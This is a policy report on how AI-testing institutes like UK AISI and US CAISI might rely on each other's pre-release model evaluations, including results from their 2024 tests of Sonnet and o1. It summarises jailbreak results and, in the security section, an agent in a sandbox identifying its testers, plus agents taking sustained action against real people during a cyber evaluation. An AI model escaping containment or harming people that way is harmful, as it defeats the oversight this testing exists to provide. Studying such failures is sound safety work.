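# Relying on a partner government's AI model evaluation instead of separate national testing

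## How governments test AI models, and why developers may be asked twice

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models, often before developers release them to the public. These tests, called evaluations, are structured checks of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Most leading developers are American, but people use their models nearly everywhere, so more than one government may want to test the same model in the same few weeks. One proposal to avoid this duplication is for a single institute to test the model and for allied governments to use its result. How much effort this would save, and what it would put at risk, depends on what a test involves.

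### From access to report

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. (It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and UK AISI is the usual abbreviation for both names.) The process starts with pre-deployment access, which means that a developer gives an outside tester access to a model before releasing it to the public.

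UK AISI asks developers for the version of the model due for release and a "helpful only" version, which complies with requests that the finished model would refuse. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further on chosen tasks. It wants this access because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked but reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got round it. UK AISI also asks for regular talks with the developer's own evaluation staff before and during testing. These staff can explain the model's abilities and safeguards and share internal test results for calibration.

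Testers write, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they get access to the model, because launch may be close by then. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and tuning, and testers can settle its details only once they have access. They practise on different tasks from the ones they score, because otherwise the score would overstate the model's ability.

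Then they run the tests, starting with those that take the least work. Automated question sets come early, and another AI model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden piece of text (a "flag") in a target computer system. Specialists may then probe the model by hand. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

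UK AISI sorted these methods into tiers, which it described as work in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, and the deepest assessments can take several more weeks.

The developer gets the findings before launch, in principle early enough to fix a safeguard that testers have broken. It does not get a certificate, because UK AISI thought the science was not mature enough for anyone to certify a model as safe. The company still decides whether to release the model. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the findings also inform dealings with national security partners and "international counterparts".

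### The institutes, and what their access rests on

The British and American institutes began one day apart, around the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. TIME reported that the two governments signed an agreement in April 2024 to develop a common approach to testing, using the same methods and infrastructure.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

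The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. Its name has since changed again. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and adds that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The agreements that govern its testing predate that change and carry the name CAISI. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased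 models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

American access is voluntary too. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a framework under which developers may offer the government early access to the models most capable of cyberattack. The order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement. It also gives the National Security Agency a role close to that of a second American tester, since the agency's director sets a classified threshold of cyber ability and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap because nobody outside checks the work. Agencies finished the framework in August 2026, but the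 White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month, so an ally that wanted to rely on American testing could not look up its terms.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In November 2024, ten governments' institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union has a statute, the AI Act, that requires developers of powerful models to disclose safety test results.

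### What a second request costs

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced CAISI's agreement with Microsoft, and UK AISI announced its own collaboration with the company, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards. Nothing suggests that Microsoft objected, but it now had to meet two governments' requirements, which overlap a good deal. Both institutes often receive models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and each needs secure access to the model and someone at the company to answer questions. CAISI's agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other US agencies may take part.

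Staff time is probably the most awkward part, because both institutes will want the few people who know how to get the best out of a new model, just when they are busy with the launch. This is an inference from what UK AISI asks for. Neither UK AISI's account nor NIST's announcement gives the hours or money a developer spends.

Delays before launch are better documented, at least as a subject of bargaining. The executive order settled on up to 30 days of government access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. These figures show that developers pushed hard for a shorter delay, though not how much each day costs them. The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", not from its public release,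 so they end earlier than they might seem to.

Whether a second government's test adds delay depends on when it happens. If a developer gives Washington 30 days and London two weeks, testing takes 30 days if both test at once and 44 if one follows the other. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. British access returned after 17 days. Had the request stood, testing in sequence would have become the rule, and developers would have had a new reason to want one of the two tests dropped.

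Involving a second tester also adds another way for secrets to leak. These secrets can include the existence and timing of an unreleased model, the developer's internal results, and methods that defeat the model's safeguards. The American order therefore calls for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. UK AISI gives each major developer and each testing exercise a code name, and restricts information to named staff.

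Such precautions have limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which staff placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off environment on their research platform. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. The exposed information was the institute's, not a developer's, and staff had set up the experiment to find such leaks. A worse, unplanned incident happened later in the year, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute disclosed the incident and had changed its security by October, though work remained. Testing a dangerous model therefore risks more than leaks, and every additional institute that runs the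 same tests has to contain that risk itself.

The only cost figures available for the institutes are annual budgets. The AI Security Institute lists £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure and the same amount the US government had committed to its institute in early 2024. Neither budget can be used to calculate a meaningful cost per test, because the British institute also pays for research and grants, while CAISI borrows evaluators from other agencies.

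Even so, the cost of testing each model is probably rising. UK AISI has found that an AI agent's measured ability goes up when testers let it use more computing power, so a cheap test can understate the danger. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised a briefing in which the institute's researchers warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An institute designs a test once and can share it. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. But every model requires new spending on elicitation, computing and expert time. An institute could save these recurring costs by using a partner's result, if it accepted that its own staff would get less practice.

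Some duplicate testing is useful, because a second team may well find a weakness that the first one missed. UK AISI argued in 2024 that there is great value in several parties attacking the problem from different angles. In the same document, it said that it picks areas where it will not duplicate work done elsewhere. I think these positions are compatible, but someone has to decide for each test whether it should be repeated.

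### What counts as reliance

Governments use similar language for many kinds of cooperation, so "reliance" needs a narrow definition. A government relies on a partner when it skips a test because the partner has already run it, and uses the partner's result in its own decision.

In parallel testing, two institutes each run their own tests on the same model, then compare or publish the results together, as the American and British institutes did with two models in late 2024. This can improve both sets of results and build the trust governments would need to rely on each other's testing, but it saves the developer little work because both institutes still need access to the model.

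A government can also read a partner's report without relying on it. At Bletchley Park, governments planned to share test results with countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, adds that this does not change each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens. If a ministry finds a British report useful but still has its own institute run every test it had planned, it is better informed but has not relied on the British evaluation.

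Three signs together show that reliance has happened. The first is that the institute chose to leave out a test. This sign was absent when Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI in September 2026. British testers could not run their pre-release tests because they had lost access, and they had not chosen to accept an American result. A government with no testers of its own may depend heavily on its allies' findings, but it does not show this sign either, since it had no test to leave out.

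The next sign is that the partner's result fed into a decision. For an institute that cannot block a release, this may be a modest decision, such as whether to press the developer for stronger safeguards, what to tell ministers, or which model to examine next. If nobody acted on the result, the government only reduced its testing.

Finally, a document records that the institute relied on its partner's result. It might be an agreement, a published evaluation or an internal test plan. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the institute skipped a test because it trusted its partner or because it ran out of time. UK AISI could easily keep such a record because it usually approves its experiments before it gets access to a model. Staff would remove a test from the plan and note whose result they were using instead.

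Suppose CAISI has finished its cyber tests on a new model, and UK AISI gets access two weeks before launch. UK AISI could spend that time on its own cyber tests, which might only confirm CAISI's result, or it could skip those tests and examine something CAISI had not. How much would UK AISI need to know about CAISI's result to rely on it as it would on its own?

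## Choosing how much to rely on a partner: the proposals

How much UK AISI would need to know about CAISI's result depends on how much of its own testing it plans to drop. A government can use a partner's work in roughly five ways, and the table lists them by how much national testing each can replace.

| Form | What the recipient gives up | What the developer saves | What the partners have to agree |
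|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | None of its tests | Very little, though two similar requests are easier to prepare for than two different ones | Terms for using each other's tasks and software |
| Sharing results | None of the tests it had planned | Nothing directly | Confidentiality, and often the developer's consent |
| Division of labour | Its tests in the partner's areas and, over time, the staff who could run them | Duplicate tests in each area | Who tests what, and by when |
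| Partial retesting | Most of its tests, apart from a sample that it repeats | Most of the second round of tests | Access to the partner's test record, and how big a mismatch triggers a full test |
| Mutual recognition | Its own test of any model that the partner has tested | The whole second round, including the request for access | Common standards, checks on each other's testers and a duty to accept results |

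Reliance in the strict sense starts when institutes divide the testing between them. An institute that borrows a partner's test questions still runs the tests itself. But sharing results can lead to reliance by accident. If staff quietly drop a test after reading a partner's report, they depend on a partner that never promised to test thoroughly or on time.

Developers save little work until the second institute stops asking for access to their models. If CAISI tested a new model's cyber abilities and UK AISI tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, each institute would run fewer tests, but the developer would still have to give both access. Partial retesting has the same drawback, because an institute needs access to the model to repeat even a sample of its partner's tests.

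The table's order is only approximate in the middle of the scale. An institute that divides the work with a partner has no evidence of its own about the partner's areas, while one that retests a sample has a little evidence about each of them. Partial retesting can therefore replace more tests than dividing the work does and still require less trust, and a cautious government might well try it first. It would need the partner's test record, meaning the tasks, code, settings, transcripts and scores behind a published result.

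Under mutual recognition, a government agrees to accept a partner's test results before seeing them. If it later refuses a result, it breaks the agreement, and the partner may refuse its results in return. Under the other arrangements, officials can read the partner's report first and order their own test if the report isn't thorough enough.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Bletchley Park statement of November 2023, agreed by leaders of ten countries and the European Union, is a proposal to share results. In the text the UK government published, governments only "will plan to" share outcomes, and only "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

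Another clause comes closer to having each model tested only once. In it, governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outside testers examine models "developed within their countries". Most leading developers are American, so dividing the work by country would leave most of it to the United States. But the clause is "without prejudice" to each government's duty to its own citizens, so Britain could still run its own test after an American one.

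The US–UK memorandum of April 2024 is mostly about methods. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes "intend to" develop "a shared approach to model evaluations" and to run at least one joint test on "a publicly accessible model". This did not require access before release, although the institutes went further within the year. They also intended to share information across all their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". In *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the US Department of Commerce promised that the two countries would share "vital information" about models' capabilities and risks, but the announcement did not oblige either side to act on that information.

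The word "contracts" probably matters most here. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access cannot freely promise to share the developer's secrets with a third party. If CAISI and UK AISI wanted a firmer agreement, they would need developers' consent, or at least terms in each testing agreement that allow them to share results.

Commitments became looser as more governments joined. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), governments listed steps that "may include" exchanging evaluations or creating them together. In their November 2024 mission statement, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". Each member decides what is appropriate, so an institute can share nothing without breaking its commitment.

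Sharing methods has gone better. In July 2026 the Network published its first best-practice guidance. According to the AI Security Institute, it covers how to make evaluations comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and log and debug tests. Members can use this advice without trusting one another's results.

Britain has also made newer agreements with individual countries, including a memorandum with Australia in May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its own institute. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries "aim to" share information and good testing practice, carry out joint research and support the Network. Australia may come to depend on British findings, since it has few testers of its own for now. The overview contains no promise that Britain will supply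 those findings or that Australia will accept them.

The UK–Canada partnership of 13 October 2026 comes closest to a division of labour. The UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two governments will be "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". Coordination could mean that each institute runs different tests and uses the other's results, or only that they avoid testing in the same week. The announcement does not specify which, and the governments have not committed to either.

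In the announcement, Britain and Canada say they want interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", such as, presumably, the way a company protects its models. They do not offer to recognise each other's test results. A less prominent clause may prove more useful, because it routes sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. These channels already carry secrets, so using them could remove one practical obstacle to sharing results before a model's release.

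None of these texts, as published, commits a government to accept another's result, and most do not commit a government to send one. A British official who dropped a test because CAISI had run it could cite several statements in favour of cooperation, but no clause requiring CAISI to give Britain a usable result.

### What researchers have proposed

Before governments can rely on each other's results, they have to decide which information they may share. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way of sorting information to decide what the British and American institutes should give the whole Network. Most other members have no leading AI companies at home and so have less direct access to information.

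The method starts with information that would be useful to share because it builds trust, agreement or other institutes' capacity. An institute then asks whether the information might be sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak might speed up AI development or endanger national security. It shares the information if both answers are no, and decides case by case if either is unclear. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network for now, though it might still share it with a particular ally.

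Thurnherr's first group, "No Brainers", contains standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute, and testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect. The "Gray Area" includes early research, forecasts of future models' capabilities, and detailed test methods. "High Trust" information includes proprietary model details, access to unreleased models, and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

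Results of a pre-release test belong in the High Trust group if the institute shares them before the model is released, and in the Gray Area if it shares them afterward. A leak before release could help a developer's competitors or a rival state, and companies might stop cooperating with an institute they no longer trusted.

Thurnherr would withhold test results from the Network before a model's release, but a government that wants to skip its own pre-release test needs its partner's result by then. This makes it harder for a large group of governments to rely on a single test. A later result can still inform ministers, but it comes too late for anyone to press the developer for stronger safeguards before launch. Checking the result is also difficult, because detailed methods can include techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities, which makes them risky to share. The safest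 items to share, such as software and standards, replace the fewest tests.

Thurnherr's sorting therefore favours reliance between two close allies over reliance across the Network. It rests on conditions that could change, as the paper acknowledges. If institutes could compel companies to hand over information, they would have less reason to fear upsetting those companies. The categories are also broad. A single score on a cyber test is surely less sensitive than the full transcript of a successful attack, yet both count as results. Finer categories might show that institutes could safely share more before release than the paper's table implies.

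Like UK AISI, Thurnherr sees value in some duplication. Thurnherr mentions the risk of a research "monoculture", in which every institute makes the same mistake, but does not build this risk into the method. This objection to reliance applies even when partners are perfectly trustworthy and keep no secrets from each other.

In March 2025, Thurnherr, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and six others published *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief on how UK AISI could work with the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. They distinguished four levels of engagement. In collaboration, staff from both bodies work on a problem together. In coordination, each body adapts its own work to the other's, so that their methods fit together and they duplicate less. In communication, neither expects the other to change anything, and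 in separation, they work independently.

The brief applies these levels to each stage of testing. The two bodies could jointly test models already released and set "clear policies on who evaluates which systems". They would run separately any tests that needed sensitive information or special access, including pre-release tests for threats to national security. So the brief, like Thurnherr's own paper, leaves out the tests that a developer would most like only one government to run.

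The brief's table of ideas lists "Mutually recognise evaluation results" as a form of collaboration, but the text never explains how it would work. It appears under interpreting evaluations, next to regular meetings about what results mean, so it may mean only that both sides would interpret a given result the same way. A nearby entry instead suggests that the two bodies duplicate their interpretations where a method is uncertain.

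The brief says more about dividing the work. It suggests that UK AISI might lead on new test methods, the most advanced capabilities and open-source software, while the AI Office might concentrate on standardising tests, fitting them into regulation and supporting independent evaluators. Both bodies might still want to test across every area, so this is largely a division of research. The brief's one suggestion that would amount to real reliance is that British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the AI Office and help companies show that they comply with the AI Act.

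A British result would then feed into a regulator's decision under European law. In March 2025 only the AI Office could have relied on its partner's evaluations, because UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation. The brief warned that specialising works only if both sides benefit. If one partner's tests reflect its own political priorities, the other may have given up work it needed.

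### What developers have asked for

Google made the most explicit request for mutual recognition in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its plan for AI. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company urged the United States to promote an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer whose model had abilities critical to national security would work with its own government on "narrowly targeted, scientifically rigorous assessments". Other countries would accept the home government's evaluation under "reciprocity arrangements" and let the model into their markets without testing it again, which would provide "test once, run everywhere" assurance.

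Google presented this as a trade issue, listing "duplicative pre-deployment testing to gain market access" among the protectionist requirements that foreign governments might impose. UK AISI could not keep a model off the British market in 2025, and it still cannot. Google's proposal would therefore have done less to reduce existing British demands than to prevent future laws, in Britain or elsewhere, that required a national test before a model could be sold.

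The arrangement would be formally reciprocal, since the United States would presumably accept a French test of a French model, but in practice other governments would mostly be accepting American results, which would also be narrow. If the United States tested only for dangers to national security, a country that waived "additional government evaluations" would have no official test of anything else.

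Google's views on disclosure make the proposal harder to accept. In the same filing, it asked the US government to oppose rules that would force companies to reveal trade secrets or give adversaries a guide to breaking a model's safeguards. The concern is reasonable, and Thurnherr partly shares it. But a foreign institute that could neither test the model nor see how the Americans had tested it would have to trust the result.

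Other developers did not publicly join Google in asking for this. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered the same White House request a day later. It asked Washington to "strengthen coordination" with foreign testing bodies, including UK AISI, and called this work essential to deploying American models securely around the world and building international trust. It did not ask for one government's test to replace another's. An industry body tends to ask for what all its members can support, so individual companies may have wanted more.

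In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models independently, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such a body could make a single round of testing more acceptable abroad if allies helped choose the tests and could see the results. If the United States controlled it in practice, allies would face the same choice that Google had offered them the year before.

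### How chemicals regulators avoid repeating tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already has a scheme of this kind for chemicals, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

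A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in several countries has to satisfy each country's regulator that it is safe. Testing one new active ingredient costs about €21.5 million, according to the OECD, so repeating the work for every country would be very expensive. Under the OECD's scheme, a laboratory in one participating country tests the substance once. The OECD's Test Guidelines set out how to carry out each kind of test, and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice govern how the laboratory plans, records and archives its work. If the laboratory has followed both, the OECD says the test "must be accepted by other participating countries for assessment purposes".

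The last three words of that rule limit what a government has to accept. A Canadian regulator has to accept a German laboratory's data on how a pesticide affects rats, and may not demand a new study merely because the first took place abroad. But it can weigh the data differently or ban the pesticide, even if Germany has decided it is safe to sell. A government that accepts another country's data still has to review it, which takes nearly two person-years for one pesticide.

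Inspections make this acceptance reasonable. Each participating country has an authority that inspects laboratories and audits some of their studies, and inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate that authority. A Canadian regulator can therefore trust a laboratory it has never visited. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study from the Asia-Pacific trade forum, counts seven non-OECD countries as full participants in 2020, including India, Brazil and Singapore.

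The savings estimate covers all of the OECD's work on chemical safety, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data is a major part. An earlier OECD estimate, published in 2010 using data from 2006 to 2008, was about €177 million a year after costs. These figures also depend on a guess about how much testing companies would have to repeat without the scheme. The OECD assumes 30% for industrial chemicals, so it expects that regulators would accept most of one another's data on these substances even without a treaty. AI institutes might likewise save less through formal recognition than a simple count of duplicate tests suggests.

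If the chemicals rule were applied to AI, UK AISI would accept CAISI's test record but draw its own conclusions. It might see the same successful cyberattacks in the transcripts and judge the danger to Britain differently from CAISI. This is more attractive than accepting an American verdict, but UK AISI would need more than a short report with a headline score.

AI testing lacks most of what makes the chemicals scheme work, starting with agreed tests. The Network's guidance is voluntary advice about good practice. Binding test methods would be harder to write for AI than for chemicals. A substance stays the same while laboratories study it, but a model's measured ability changes with the tools and computing power that testers give it, and developers may replace the model within months. By the time governments agreed on a detailed test, it might be too easy to provide any information about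 newer models.

There is also no outside authority to audit how CAISI or UK AISI runs a test and certify the work to other governments. The Oxford brief suggests "consistent ways to accredit evaluation developers", which would be a start, but this concerns the people who design tests, not the institutes that run them. Governments might also find it harder to let foreigners inspect a national security body than a commercial laboratory.

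AI testing also lacks the legal basis that the chemicals scheme has. That scheme rests on binding decisions of the OECD's Council, and it is useful because national laws already require safety data. American AI testing is voluntary, and The Next Web reported in May 2026 that companies could leave their agreements with CAISI at any time. A promise to accept American results would be of little use for a model whose developer had declined testing. This may change, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

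Finally, chemical regulators can see test data without one another's permission, because the manufacturer pays for the study and can submit it to every government that asks. In AI, a government institute runs the test and holds the record, part of which may be classified. Developers could partly solve this problem by passing on whatever an institute tells them. If a company gave UK AISI the findings it had received from CAISI, the British testers could at least decide, without waiting for a treaty, which tests to drop.

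For now, an agreement modelled on the chemicals scheme would have to begin with the few tests that two institutes already run in much the same way. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested the same two models, which gave them a chance to find out how many such tests they had.

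## What the US and UK each tested in late 2024

Before the American and British institutes tested models in parallel, they shared results from testing done by one of them. In June 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. UK AISI then shared its results with US AISI under the memorandum that the two governments had signed in April. This is roughly the arrangement that supporters of a single test want.

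Even so, US AISI did not rely on the British test in the strict sense, because it had no test of its own to skip. It had signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI only that August. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said at the time that the American work would build on the earlier British test.

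In autumn 2024, US AISI tested Anthropic's upgraded version of Sonnet itself instead of asking Britain for its results again. UK AISI also tested the model, and each institute tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. UK AISI lists both exercises as joint evaluations, although that term fits the reports better than the tests.

### How the institutes ran the tests

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. The institutes gave each developer their initial findings before launch. They called the access period "limited", but neither report gives its length or describes any change that a developer made in response to the findings.

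According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI, both institutes followed UK AISI's usual method of using practice tasks to fix faulty prompts and tools before running the full set. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and ran everything again.

The institutes also built their agents to the same basic design. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out in a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. But each institute chose its own tasks and limits and ran its own tests.

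The table sets out who did what, drawing on that report and on the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Model and area | US AISI's tasks | UK AISI's tasks | Whose results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: biology | 1,166 public multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench | Undisclosed | US only |
| Sonnet: cyber | 40 public hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, and some manual probing | Both |
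| Sonnet: software and AI development | Nine public machine learning tasks from MLAgentBench | 14 groups of software, AI development and general reasoning tasks | Both |
| Sonnet: safeguards | Four attacks, using public harmful requests | Several attacks, using public and private harmful requests | Both |
| o1: biology | The same LAB-Bench question sets, some also in open-ended form | Undisclosed | US only |
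| o1: cyber | The same 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private | Both |
| o1: software and AI development | MLAgentBench again, with new limits | A revised set of task groups | Both |
| o1: safeguards | None reported | None reported | Neither |

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 without all the protections it planned for the public release, so an attack on that version would have revealed little about the finished product. This may explain the gap in the last row, though the institutes did not give it as their reason.

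### What they found in Sonnet

For biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. The questions cover DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in scientific papers. PhD-level experts had already answered them, so US AISI could compare the model's scores with theirs. On the sequence and cloning questions, where the experts could use outside tools, US AISI gave the model a programming environment with standard biology software.

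Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. The tools made a clear difference on the sequence questions and none on the cloning questions. US AISI published these comparisons as bar charts without most of the scores, so another institute could see the pattern but would need the underlying data to check it.

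US AISI's questions tested ordinary research skills, which could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. The institute acknowledged that the questions did not test whether the model knew how to make biological weapons or would help someone who was plainly trying to make them.

For software, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which a model must improve another AI system, for example by making it better at identifying sea creatures in photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% matches the best human entry. Sonnet averaged 57%. The next-best model, the June version of Sonnet, scored 48% in the report's summary and 46% in its results table. Either way, the difference was not statistically significant.

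UK AISI used a broader set of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Some would take a human expert a few minutes, while one, efficiently removing duplicates from a large dataset, would take about six hours. Sonnet succeeded in 66% of attempts at software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the June version. In general reasoning it scored 47%, and the next best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 35%. On the machine learning tasks it scored 5%, and the other models scored 0%.

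UK AISI had not run some of the tasks behind these figures the intended number of times, and it had labelled some attempts "incomplete" without recording whether the model or the testing system had failed. It thought it had dealt with most of these problems but warned that it could not rule out some bias in the scores, which a partner would want to know.

The safeguard results were clearer. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI mainly used an attack it had built from a publicly known technique for the June version of Sonnet, and did not adjust it for the upgrade. The new model still complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, on a single attempt, and with 97.8% within five attempts. On private questions about crime that UK AISI wrote with advice from the Home Office, Britain's interior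 ministry, the figures were 71.8% and 85.3%.

Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and so less useful to a criminal. UK AISI checked for this by applying the attack to difficult but harmless science questions. Sonnet got 60.6% of them right without the attack and 60.1% with it. Another simple attack raised the model's compliance with harmful agent tasks, such as fraud carried out with simulated tools, from 12.9% to 84.4%.

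US AISI tried four attacks with HarmBench requests and had another model rate each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally detailed help). When US AISI made the requests directly, 98% of the answers scored 1, but under each attack at least half scored 4 or 5.

One of those four attacks was also UK AISI's main attack, so both institutes used the same attack on the same model, with requests from the same three categories of the same collection. This was the closest they came to duplicating a test. If US AISI had accepted the British result, it could have dropped one of its four attacks, but Anthropic would have saved almost nothing because US AISI still needed the model for its other tests.

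Repeating the attack also provided evidence of how useful the model's answers were. On the HarmBench requests, UK AISI had counted only whether the model complied, and a model can comply with a vague or useless answer. US AISI's ratings suggest that many of the answers were detailed enough to be useful. These ratings were fairly rough. US AISI's automated grader gave the same score as its staff on only 32 of 50 sample answers, though it was rarely more than one point out. UK AISI's staff agreed with their own grader more than 90% of the time on this attack, but they were checking a simpler yes-or-no judgement.

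### What they found in o1

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and made no claims about any other version.

In biology, o1 scored below the human experts on every question set except tables. With software tools, it came close to them on sequences. When US AISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer, o1 matched the experts. US AISI did not repeat this on the sequence questions because doing so for all 600 would have cost too much.

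US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without the multiple-choice options, to see whether the models had been getting answers by elimination. Scores generally fell, but many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as 380 when the answer was 379. Strict marking gave these no more credit than answers that were far off, so a government that saw only the scores might underestimate the model's ability.

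On the American software test, o1 averaged 48% and the best of the other models averaged 49%. In UK AISI's tests, o1 scored 50% on software engineering, well below the upgraded Sonnet's 67%. It scored 57% on general reasoning, about the same as o1-preview, the earlier version OpenAI released in September. Both o1 and Sonnet scored 2% on machine learning.

The British software average included one group of tasks that asked the model to use external tools that might be faulty and to give a correct answer even if one was. On these tasks, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and o1-preview 73%. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's newer model had become so much worse at the underlying skill, and the early version's trouble with tools may explain at least part of the gap. The headline figure of 50% doesn't show this gap, but UK AISI also published the scores for each group.

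Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with its cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The cyber specialists read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the model might perform in real operations. Those opinions could be more useful to an ally than another percentage score, but the published report does not present them separately.

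### Did either institute rely on the other?

Britain seems to have run its own biology tests on Sonnet rather than leaving them to the Americans, but it kept the results private. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out on the day the Sonnet report was published that only the American biology results had appeared. The report says that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", which implies that it had findings to publish. The same part of the report says both institutes assessed the model's biological abilities. The o1 report uses the same wording.

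UK AISI did not explain why it withheld them. It may have tested more sensitive abilities than US AISI did, in which case publishing the questions or answers could have helped someone misuse the model. This is a guess, but it fits with US AISI having used questions that anyone could download. If UK AISI was testing whether Sonnet could help someone build a weapon, the American result would have been a poor substitute, because US AISI had not tested for that.

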